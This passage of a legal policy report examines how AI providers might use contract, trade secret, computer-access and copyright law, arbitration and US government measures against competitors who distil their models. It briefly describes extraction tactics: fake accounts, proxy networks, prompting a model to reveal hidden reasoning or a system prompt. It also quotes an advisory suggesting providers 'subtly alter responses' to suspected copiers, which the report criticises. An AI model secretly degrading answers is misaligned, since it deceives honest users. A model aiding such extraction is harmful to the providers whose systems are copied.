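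Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to help anyone else build a competitor, which gives Anthropic a claim against the operator. A claim against the developer is harder to make. Variant's *License to Distill*, an essay by a venture capital firm that wants distillation to stay legal, suggests that the provider would have to show that the developer and the reseller acted together. The provider could also sue the developer for deliberately causing the reseller to break its contract, but it would need to prove that the developer knew of the contract. That is plausible if the developer was paying the network because the provider had refused to deal with it.

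### When copyright law displaces a contract

In the United States, copyright law is federal and contract law is mostly state law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers, such as text, and asserts a right equivalent to one that copyright grants, such as the right to stop other people from making copies.

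Variant points out that a contract claim can fail because it resembles a copyright claim, even when nobody owns a copyright in the material. AI-written answers probably have no copyright, so a provider probably can't sue for copyright infringement, and it may also be unable to sue for breach of contract.

Henderson and Lemley base much of their case against the providers' terms on this problem. Providers disclaim ownership of the answers, or even transfer it to the customer, but then forbid the customer to use the answers to compete with them. In effect, they create a private copyright for themselves in material that copyright law does not protect. Henderson and Lemley expect such restrictions to face an "uphill battle" in court, and they think courts are less likely to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses. They would mostly welcome that result, since the bans discourage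 honest research and protect incumbents. They want legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its text that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern then appeared in lyrics that Google displayed. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued Google and Google's supplier for breaking its terms of service, which banned commercial copying. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced the contract claim, even though Genius had something very like a working provenance signal.

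The best counterargument to Henderson and Lemley comes from an older case, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. ProCD had compiled millions of telephone listings, which are facts and so have no copyright of their own, and sold them cheaply to consumers on discs under a licence that banned commercial use. Zeidenberg bought the discs and resold the listings on the internet. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract restrains only the people who accept it, while a copyright restrains everyone.

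On that view, privity saves the providers' terms, because a ban that binds only the parties to a contract is much less like a copyright. Providers can also distinguish themselves from Genius, whose lyrics anyone could read on a public page. Anthropic's computers generate each of Claude's answers on request, for a customer who has logged in and agreed to pay. It seems reasonable to let a company attach conditions to a service that it could have refused to supply.

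Variant gives two reasons why a court might still side with the copier. Every customer has to accept the same standard terms, so the ban starts to work like a right enforceable against everyone. And once a provider has given customers the answers, its only right to stop anyone from using them is the one its contract creates. A provider might avoid the question by arguing that text without a human author falls outside the scope of copyright, so federal law would have no reason to override the contract. This argument is clever but largely untested.

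Neither appeals court's ruling binds the federal courts in California, where the providers' contracts send most disputes that are not arbitrated. Two cases in those courts are closer to the providers' situation.

X, the social network, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells website data, for scraping posts in breach of X's terms. According to Variant, the court in *X v. Bright Data* accepted that the terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. X had described harm only from the copying and sale of the posts, not from the access itself, and copyright law displaced a claim for that harm.

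In the second case, Reddit sued Anthropic under state law, accusing it of scraping Reddit's pages in breach of the user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were copyright claims, which would have allowed defenses such as fair use. Variant reports that in March 2026 the federal court held that copyright law had not displaced any of Reddit's claims for the purpose of deciding which court should hear them, and sent the case back to state court. The court treated Reddit's claim for unjust enrichment (a benefit gained unfairly at someone else's expense) as more than a complaint about copying because it rested on bypassed safeguards, broken access restrictions and misrepresentations.

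Anthropic would now find it awkward to argue that copyright law does not displace its own terms, because a copier's lawyers would quote the opposite argument from its filings in the Reddit case. But the damage is probably smaller than Variant suggests, since judges usually hold a company to an earlier position only if it won with that position, and Anthropic lost. The ruling may even help Anthropic, because its complaint against a copier who used fake accounts would closely resemble Reddit's complaint against it. The help is limited, because the ruling decided only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic may still be able to raise displacement as a defence in the state court.

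Together, these decisions make a ban on training rival models a weak basis for a lawsuit by itself, particularly against a customer who used one account opened under a real name. Terms that govern access are much more likely to be enforceable. A promise not to open accounts under false names, for example, has little to do with copying, so copyright law is unlikely to override it.

### Proving a loss

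A provider may be unable to prove that it lost money when a customer broke its access terms. Contract damages compensate for losses, and a copier who pays the normal price brings in revenue. In the earlier example of 16 million answers, the provider would have received $720,000. It could claim for discounts that the copier got by deceit, or perhaps for the cost of staff who spent weeks tracing the accounts, but these sums are small compared with the value of a frontier model.

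The large loss, if there is one, comes from customers who leave for the student model. To recover it, the provider has to rely on the output term, which a court may find preempted. The provider also has to show that those customers left because the extracted answers made the student better or cheaper, and the student might have been as good or as cheap without them.

Anthropic's standard terms make the problem worse. They exclude lost profits for both sides and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception is the duty to cover the other side against third-party claims. Read literally, the cap also applies to a customer who copies Claude, so the most a copier could owe for breaking the contract is roughly what it had already paid for the answers. At the 4.5 cents an exchange assumed earlier, an average account in the February campaigns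 would have paid about $30. If an arbitrator treated all of MiniMax's accounts as one customer, the cap on 13 million exchanges would be about $585,000.

Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer who breaks the main restrictions can owe lost profits. The agreement's cap on liability does not apply to wilful misconduct, which presumably includes deliberate extraction.

Anthropic could try to get round its own cap on damages by suing over the false identities as fraud, alongside its contract claim. California's Civil Code does not let people use a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also applies to clauses that only limit damages. But it left such clauses in force for a pure breach of contract, where the defendant has broken no duty except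 the promise.

An injunction might be more useful than damages, and the cap does not apply to it. Both companies' terms allow for one. A court could order a copier to stop querying the teacher model and might, less probably, order it to stop selling the student model. Neither order would have much effect on a student model whose weights are already public, as Kimi K2.5's were.

### Objections from competition law

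A copier can also argue that a ban on building rivals is illegal. A company may generally refuse to deal with a competitor, but selling to everybody on condition that no buyer competes is arguably an agreement to restrain competition. Variant notes that courts examine agreements more closely than refusals. Henderson and Lemley think competition law could make some of these bans unenforceable.

The copier would have to show that the ban actually harms competition, which is difficult when several providers sell comparable models and a developer can also learn from open ones. Harm would be easier to show if every strong model carried the same ban, because a newcomer could not avoid it by learning from a different strong model. All four providers compared here had such a ban.

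California law governs most of these contracts, and its rule sounds stricter. The state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful business. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), however, the state's supreme court held that judges should weigh the effects of a restraint between businesses before striking it down. A narrow ban should survive that test more easily than a wide one. OpenAI can argue that it only stops customers from using its answers to train competing models, and that it makes exceptions. Anthropic has to defend a ban on building any competing service, and as Claude takes on more kinds of work, fewer software companies are clearly outside that ban. A rule against giving false account details is not at risk, because it doesn't restrain honest business.

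### Arbitration and copiers abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Anthropic's terms give the parties 45 days to settle first, and OpenAI's give them 60. Henderson and Lemley urged policymakers not to rely on these terms until a test case had settled the law. Arbitration makes such a case less likely, because an arbitrator's decision is usually private and sets no precedent.

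Arbitration does have an advantage against a company in China, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad. The two countries have no such treaty for court judgments. Variant describes the claims against Chinese developers as a right without a remedy, since a provider could win a judgment in California and rarely enforce it, and this is fair as a description of court judgments. Chinese courts can still refuse to enforce an arbitration award if the losing side never agreed to arbitrate, or if enforcement would offend China's public policy. A developer that reached Claude through a proxy network would certainly say that it had agreed to nothing, and after the Commerce Ministry's statements, the public-policy objection would be easy to make.

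### Terms that would bind better

A provider could improve its position considerably by changing its contracts, most simply by negotiating them. Variant predicts that courts will be far more reluctant to displace a bargain between two sophisticated companies than standard terms that everyone has to accept. A negotiated contract also avoids most disputes about who agreed, because it identifies a real company as the other party. It can add promises that standard terms lack, such as a promise to keep certain technical information confidential. A provider can afford to negotiate with a few hundred large customers, but the reported campaigns used tens of thousands of mostly small accounts.

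A provider can also require resellers to bind their customers. Anthropic already does this for US government agencies that buy Claude through a reseller, Carahsoft, under a version of its *Commercial Terms of Service*. The agency orders from Carahsoft, but its contract on the use of Claude is directly with Anthropic and includes the same bans on competing, reselling and reverse engineering. If the agency or one of its users breaks the terms, Anthropic can cut off access. This version also lifts the limits on damages in cases of fraud. The standard terms lack this exception, but Anthropic could easily add it.

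Where a direct contract is impractical, the reseller's contract with its customer can name the provider as a beneficiary. California lets a third party enforce a contract made expressly for its benefit. Honest resellers can pass duties down a chain this way, each responsible for the next. The duties stop at the first reseller that sells to anyone who pays, so the provider must also give resellers a reason to check their customers, such as liability for what those customers do.

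An audit right would make copying easier to prove. Anthropic's customers must already cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including about their identity and how they use Claude. But this duty supports Anthropic's usage policy, and a customer could argue that it does not cover training records. A stronger clause would let an independent auditor examine the training data for any model the customer releases within, say, two years. American law leaves companies largely free to agree to this, and refusing the audit would itself be a breach, which is far easier to prove than copying. The auditor should be independent partly because rivals who see each other's plans can raise concerns under competition law. Few developers would open their training data for an ordinary API account, so the clause suits customers who want special access, such as full reasoning traces or very high volumes.

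A provider could avoid having to prove its losses by fixing the damages in the contract. California enforces such clauses in business contracts unless the party in breach shows that the amount was unreasonable when the contract was made. The amount has to be an honest estimate of the likely harm, since courts will not enforce a penalty. These clauses suit extraction because the actual loss is hard to calculate. A flat $10 million for any breach would probably fail because a student project would owe as much as a country's leading AI company. A charge of 50 cents for every answer used in training would come to $500 for a thousand answers and $6.5 million for MiniMax's 13 million.

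X adopted a clause of this kind after its defeat by Bright Data. Since November 2024, its terms have charged $15,000 per million posts to anyone who accesses more than a million in a day. Because the charge is for access, it gives X the kind of damages it had failed to describe in court. At that rate, 13 million exchanges would cost $195,000, which a large developer could easily pay. A provider could justify a higher rate, because an answer from a frontier model costs more to produce than a social media post, but it would need evidence for its figure. The best evidence would be a price at which it had licensed answers for training. A defendant could still raise the preemption argument against a fixed sum for breaking an output term, whatever the amount.

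Under all these clauses, the provider still has to collect from a company that may be abroad or exist only on paper. The provider can avoid this by requiring customers to pay a deposit before they get high-volume access and to forfeit it after a proven breach. Courts treat a forfeited deposit much as they treat damages fixed in advance, so it too has to be proportionate to the likely harm. Because many of a detector's alarms may be false, the provider should not hold the money or decide the case itself. A neutral escrow agent could hold the deposit until an arbitrator rules. At $1,000 per account, a network with 24,000 accounts would have to tie up $24 million, so it would need far more capital than it does now. A small business with one account would also have to find $1,000 and wait to get it back.

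## Trade secret, computer access and copyright law

Some legal claims do not require a contract, so a provider can bring them against a developer who bought answers from a proxy network and never accepted any terms. Most of these claims depend on how the copier got the answers, so a copier who used fake accounts is much more exposed to them than a customer who paid under its own name and then trained a rival model.

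### What the secret would be

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also prove misappropriation, for example that somebody acquired the secret by improper means or used it knowing that someone else had. Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but the Act expressly excludes reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works, from the definition.

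A model's weights and its developer's training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but someone who collects the model's answers never sees them. The answers are unlikely to qualify, because the provider gives them to customers who may publish them.

The litigator Sarah Tishler discusses a more ambitious theory in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Under this theory, the secret is everything the model has learned, which its owner makes available only as a paid service. But a student model learns to approximate what the teacher does, and competitors are normally free to study what a product does. According to Variant, no court has accepted that answers collected in bulk can be treated as equivalent to the secrets behind them.

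Hidden reasoning traces would probably support a stronger trade secret claim, because providers withhold them from every customer. Anthropic's encryption and checks on edited conversations are good evidence of reasonable precautions. A copier who tricks the model into revealing its original reasoning has obtained the secret text. The claim would not cover a copier who trained only on final answers, or on the traces that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned openly.

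Toner suggests that a court might treat recreating a competitor's training data through distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The argument would be strongest where the competitor trains its own smaller models on similar answers, as Google does for Gemini Flash.

### Insurance quotes and mass collection

The most useful precedent for providers involves Compulife, which compiled a database of life insurance rates and let the public look up quotes on a website. Competitors hired someone to collect quotes with a bot. The trial judge rejected Compulife's trade secret claim over this scraping because anyone could get a quote from the site.

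In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, overturned that decision. It held that a collection can be a secret even if each item in it is public, and that taking enough items must at some point amount to taking the collection. It compared using the bot to photographing a DuPont chemical plant from a plane, which an earlier court had found improper even though DuPont had left the plant visible from the air.

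In the 2020 decision, the court wrote only that collecting more than is humanly possible "may well be" improper, and it left the question to a new trial. Variant, however, describes the decision as a finding that the bot was an improper means. In the second appeal, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a finding that the competitors were liable, but stressed that scraping can be perfectly legitimate. These competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code to obtain between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. Nobody knew what share of the database that was, but Compulife had lost sales, and the court accepted that the competitors had taken enough to threaten its business.

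The case is only partly analogous to copying a language model, because the three million quotes were parts of Compulife's database, whereas 16 million of Claude's answers contain none of its parameters. A provider can therefore use the case more to prove improper means than to identify a secret.

Improper means are fairly easy to prove when someone used fake accounts, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an example. One of Compulife's competitors had lied in an email to get access to its database, and the court thought in 2020 that this could qualify. A developer that buys from a proxy network can also be liable if it had reason to know that the network obtained the secret by deceit. The Eleventh Circuit, applying Florida law, held each defendant responsible for Compulife's whole loss, although their roles had differed. If other courts did the same, a provider could collect the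 full amount from whichever developer or reseller had the money.

A paying customer can argue that it only reverse-engineered a service it had bought. The provider's terms forbid this, but Tishler considers it unsettled whether breaking such a term counts as improper means. A federal trial court in California held in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012) that it did not. If other courts agree, the provider has only its contract claim.

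The customer may also deny having trained on the answers. In a 2026 trial, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but added that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks a court may soon have to rule on such a defence.

A lawsuit by OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool to doctors, could have tested some of these questions. In February 2025 the company accused its competitor Pathway Medical of using stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and prompting it to reveal its system prompt (Bloomberg Law, *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Pathway replied that querying a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. A system prompt is easier to identify as a secret than a model's general abilities, because it is a specific text that its owner keeps hidden.

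The court never decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing lawsuit against Doximity, but the two companies settled a year later, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

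### Computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A company suing over copied data must usually show that the violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for searching it was irrelevant. A customer with a valid account is in much the same position, even if it uses the answers to train a rival model.

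A copier who comes back after a ban is easier to sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Power Ventures had no authorisation once Facebook had told it in writing to stop. Breaking the terms of use would not have been enough by itself. National Law Review describes a case with the opposite result, in which hiQ kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had blocked it. Anyone could read those pages without permission, so LinkedIn had little authorisation to revoke. An API that requires an account is much more like Facebook than like LinkedIn's public pages.

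A provider planning to sue should write to the company it suspects and withdraw all permission to use its service. Otherwise, the copier can argue that the provider issued the login itself, even if it was misled into doing so. Anthropic's rule against serving Chinese-owned companies may not solve this problem, since a court could treat it as another term of use. If the copier returns through a proxy network, the provider must also prove that the banned company sent the new queries.

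Some companies have proved unauthorised access but still lost because they did not meet the $5,000 loss requirement. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court associated "loss" with technological harm such as corrupted files, and collecting a model's answers does not corrupt anything. Other courts, including in *Power Ventures*, have counted the cost of investigating. If five engineers spent two weeks tracing accounts at $100 an hour, the $40,000 cost would meet the requirement. But the provider might recover only that amount, because the value of the copied abilities would not count as a loss.

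A provider could also sue for trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's personal property. The claim usually requires some harm to the property, and Variant points out that a paying customer's queries only use capacity the provider is selling. The claim would be slightly stronger against users of free trial accounts, but the provider would still have to show that their queries strained its computers.

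### Copyright

To sue for copyright infringement, a provider must own a copyright and show that the copier reproduced protected parts of the work. American copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so the Copyright Office refuses to protect material that AI generated by itself. The legal scholars Ginsburg and Budiardjo argue that the person who trained the machine, or the one who requested the output, can often count as its author. Their argument would rarely help a provider, because the copier wrote the prompts and the provider's terms transfer any rights in the answers to the customer.

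Copyright probably does not protect the weights either, because an automated process sets them and copyright does not cover processes or systems. Even if copyright did cover weights, the provider would have to argue that each answer is an adaptation of them, as a film is an adaptation of a novel, and Variant expects that argument to fail. These problems are the same whether the copier used fake accounts or paid for access honestly.

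A copier sued over a valid copyright would plead fair use, which permits some copying without permission. A September 2026 decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, favours providers on this point. Thomson Reuters's editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law that appear above court opinions on its Westlaw service. A startup, ROSS Intelligence, used material derived from the headnotes to train a competing legal search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the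 first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

The ruling does not give providers the copyright they lack, since people wrote the headnotes. The trial court had also limited its decision to AI that does not generate content. Kevin Madigan, writing for a group that represents rights holders, expects the reasoning to matter for generative AI as well (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. That doctrine would be another obstacle for providers, because the answer to a programming or maths problem is often a few lines that any competent person would write in much the same words.

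Providers also rely on fair use to defend their own training. When authors sued Anthropic over books it had used for training, the court accepted this defence for the training itself, and Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The ROSS decision may make it easier for providers to claim fair use while denying it to those who copy their models, because a student model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot is not an obvious substitute for a novel. Authors who think chatbots reduce their sales will not accept that distinction.

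The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. If the answers have no copyright, this claim fails as well. A paying customer who uses only its own account circumvents nothing, and using fake accounts might not count as circumvention either. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a competitor had entered a database with a password issued to someone else, and the court found that it had not evaded any technical measure. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), however, the court found that software that defeated Ticketmaster's test for bots likely did circumvent such a measure. A copier who gets past a provider's technical checks is closer to the Ticketmaster case, but the provider still has to name a copyrighted work that the checks protect, which might be a system prompt written by people.

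### Suing a company abroad

An American court can rule against a Chinese developer only if it has jurisdiction over the company. Sending millions of queries to an American provider gives the court a reasonable basis for jurisdiction, though a developer that used a proxy network may argue that it never dealt with the United States.

The provider then has to deliver the court papers. China requires foreign claimants to do this through a government office under the Hague Service Convention, which can take a year or more. American courts have disagreed about whether claimants can use email instead. If the provider has used the official route and heard nothing for six months, the judge can enter a default judgment.

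Trade secret law reaches further abroad than the other claims. The American statute covers conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the misappropriation. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago let Motorola recover damages based on the worldwide sales of Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, because Hytera had marketed the radios in the United States. A developer that offered its student model to American customers could face the same argument.

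The training records would be difficult to obtain because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can treat missing records as evidence against a defendant, which would make copying easier to prove but would not make it easier to collect any money.

Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017 on the basis of reciprocity, although no treaty requires them to. But the 2021 guidance on foreign judgments from China's Supreme People's Court excluded those on intellectual property and unfair competition, so a provider would do better to look for assets outside mainland China. Alibaba has foreign subsidiaries and cloud customers, whereas a small Chinese laboratory that earns most of its money at home may have little abroad to seize.

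The provider could instead sue companies that use the student model in the United States. They can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it contained misappropriated secrets. Beck Reed Riden notes that this rule is hard to apply to a startup that downloaded an open model several steps removed from the copying. The White House has publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, so an American company using K3 would find it harder to plead ignorance, though the accusation is not proof. Suing would also be awkward for Anthropic if these companies were its customers.

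### European and Chinese law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) lets people study and test a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if they are under no valid duty not to. It forbids unauthorised access and other conduct contrary to honest commercial practice, so a copier who used fake accounts would face legal risk in Europe too. A paying customer who copies a model may have less legal protection than in the United States, because the directive's preamble recognises that a contract can rule out reverse engineering, subject to limits in other laws. It is also unclear whether the right to study a product covers a model that stays on the provider's computers.

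The directive also lets a court ban the sale in the EU of products that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired secret, if the seller ought to have known that the secret was unlawfully acquired. A provider might use this rule against a student model sold in the EU, if the court accepted that a model counts as "goods" and that the provider had identified a genuine secret.

Chinese courts have protected a model's parameters directly. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had a model that turned users into cartoon characters. The camera app B612 then introduced a similar effect, using a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that Douyin's investment in the model deserved protection and that B612's use of the model's structure and parameters was unfair competition. The ruling does not cover ordinary distillation,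 which doesn't copy a model's structure or parameters.

A newer provision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law looks more useful. Since October 2025 it has forbidden companies to use fraud, or to evade technical controls, to obtain data that another company lawfully holds. This seems to cover the use of fake accounts but not honest paid access. An American provider would have to persuade a Chinese court that it "holds" answers its model generates on request. It would also have to show harm to its lawful interests and to market competition, which is harder for Anthropic because it refuses to sell Claude in China. A Chinese judgment would be the easiest to collect from a Chinese company, but few providers are likely to seek one because China's Commerce Ministry has called the accusations groundless.

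Copyright would not help the provider avoid these difficulties. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it held that the author was the user who had written the prompts and adjusted the settings. If a court applied the same reasoning to Claude's answers, the copyright would belong to whoever had prompted Claude in order to copy it.

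## Government measures and cooperation between providers

A provider that sues a foreign company for copying its model has to win in court and then find assets to seize. Without a trial, a government can bar its own firms from selling chips to that company, freeze the company's money in domestic banks, and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Its intelligence agencies may also know who runs a proxy network when the provider can see only the network's accounts.

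By late November 2026, the United States had accused companies, advised providers and lobbied other governments, but had announced no penalty specifically for distillation.

### The April memorandum

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes what the administration promises in NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. The administration will tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, including the actors and tactics involved. It will also help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

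The promise to share intelligence is the most useful, because providers cannot get that information on their own. The promise to explore measures commits the government to very little. As The Next Web reported, the memorandum is a policy statement that does not bind companies, and the White House announced no sanctions with it.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the promises reasonable but compared them to the measures that had failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property over the previous 20 years. Uren mainly objected that the memorandum did not mention export controls on chips, perhaps because President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, also called for a policy linking distillation to chip access, and for specific ways to hold copiers accountable.

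The State Department told its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. These warnings do not seem to have had much immediate effect. If Anthropic's dates are right, Alibaba's campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

In June President Trump issued a directive, NSPM-11, ordering officials including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to develop ways to protect frontier models from theft and copying. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, they are to work with "willing private-sector companies", so providers can decline to take part.

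### What the September advisory recommends

The advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI is also voluntary. It recommends that AI companies improve their detection, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another.

To detect copying, the agencies suggest looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and accounts with the traffic of a large business. The first sign fits the agencies' description of copiers who buy flat-price subscriptions and share them among developers. But a startup that has just launched a popular product might show the other two. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that heavy business use can look like copying, so high volume alone does not prove copying.

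The advice to "subtly alter responses" is more troublesome, because it would secretly worsen the answers of honest customers whom a detector flags by mistake. The agencies report that copiers run sophisticated quality checks to detect whether a provider has altered its answers. Few honest customers run such checks, so they might be slower than the copiers to notice.

### Sharing clues between competitors

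The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare observations, because copiers spread their queries over many services. Suppose a proxy network opens 300 accounts with each of four providers and pays for all of them with the same 60 cards. Each provider sees five accounts per card, which could be a small company with several teams. Together, the providers would see 20 accounts per card across four competing services, which is much harder to explain as legitimate use.

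Providers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Useful information to share includes technical traces of an attack, patterns that identify a network of fake accounts, and descriptions of new tactics. Providers can share all of this without handing over their customers' ordinary conversations.

Sharing clues does little good if some companies don't act on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked other American providers and cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own, because copying would otherwise move to less protected services. A copier who wants worked solutions to programming problems may not care whether they come from Claude or another model. A lax reseller undermines Anthropic more directly,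 by selling Claude's own answers to customers Anthropic would refuse. Such a company also has a financial reason to stay lax, since it keeps the copier's fees while the whole industry faces competition from the copier's model.

Competition law makes providers cautious about cooperating. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually weigh the harm an information exchange does to competition against its benefits. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information will probably pass this test. But company lawyers have to consider each case separately, and Bloomberg reported in April that companies still shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what the existing guidance allowed.

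Under competition law, a provider should be fairly safe telling a competitor that a particular card paid for 200 fake accounts. Exchanging prices, product plans or customer lists would not be safe, because competitors could use them to avoid competing. An agreement among providers not to serve a particular company is also risky, since the law can treat it as a group boycott.

Providers also have a practical reason to avoid joint bans. Zhou reports that Anthropic's new detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of mistakes per million honest accounts. A customer on a shared blacklist could lose access to every leading closed model because of one provider's mistake. Each provider should therefore treat a competitor's warning as a reason to investigate, and decide for itself whether to close the account.

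Companies faced a similar problem when sharing information about hacking. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that competition law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress protected such sharing the following year in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The Act may not cover information about distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. This exclusion might apply to a customer who pays under a real name and trains a rival model on the answers. Fake accounts and attempts to extract hidden reasoning fit the definition better. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

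Just Security proposes that the two agencies issue a similar statement about AI, and that Congress then add a legal safe harbour for sharing information about listed security risks. This seems a sensible reform that would require few resources, provided it covers only evidence of abuse. A broader exemption could let the leading providers agree on common terms that forbid building competing models, which would strengthen the argument that those terms harm competition.

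### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress deal with distillation or with Chinese models more generally.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identify foreign copiers and proxy networks, and allow sanctions on them | House committee approved it in April |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill | Ban the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and models derived from them | Senate committee version, October |
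| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Ban federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |

Only H.R. 8283 is mainly about extraction. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it in the U.S. House on 15 April as the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

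As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Under the last condition, even a foreign company that pays for access under its own name could face American sanctions for breaking a contract term that an American court might refuse to enforce. The bill's penalties apply only to foreign companies.

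The government could infer a copier's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, coordinated accounts, or queries whose timing matches another model's development schedule. This would help in cases like MiniMax's, where the provider cannot see the training.

If the bill became law, the State Department and other agencies would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted American models or run networks of fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the entities that had copied models. The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for providers to report attacks. It would also send the findings to Congress and update them every year for three years.

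Within 210 days, a committee of officials would also have to vote on whether to restrict exports to those who copied models and the networks that helped them. In the original text, this vote covers only attacks after the government finishes its first assessment. The companies accused in 2026 could therefore avoid the vote by stopping before then, though the president could still impose sanctions for their earlier attacks.

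Just Security values the assessment because public evidence does not show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. Officials with access to intelligence might learn more, but the bill gives them no power to inspect a Chinese company's training records. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the sharing platforms and reports to need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million by 2031. It also expected "very few" additional people and entities to face penalties.

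In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which is more likely to become law than most standalone bills. By October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The two chambers were still working out a common text in early December.

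The Senate committee's ban on Chinese models would apply whether or not their developers had copied anyone. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.AI (as Zhipu), among others, and extends to models "substantially derived" from theirs, including by distillation. This could affect American developers such as Thinking Machines, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling. Thinking Machines might have to show that Inkling is not substantially derived from Kimi before selling it to the Defense Department.

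### What the Entity List does

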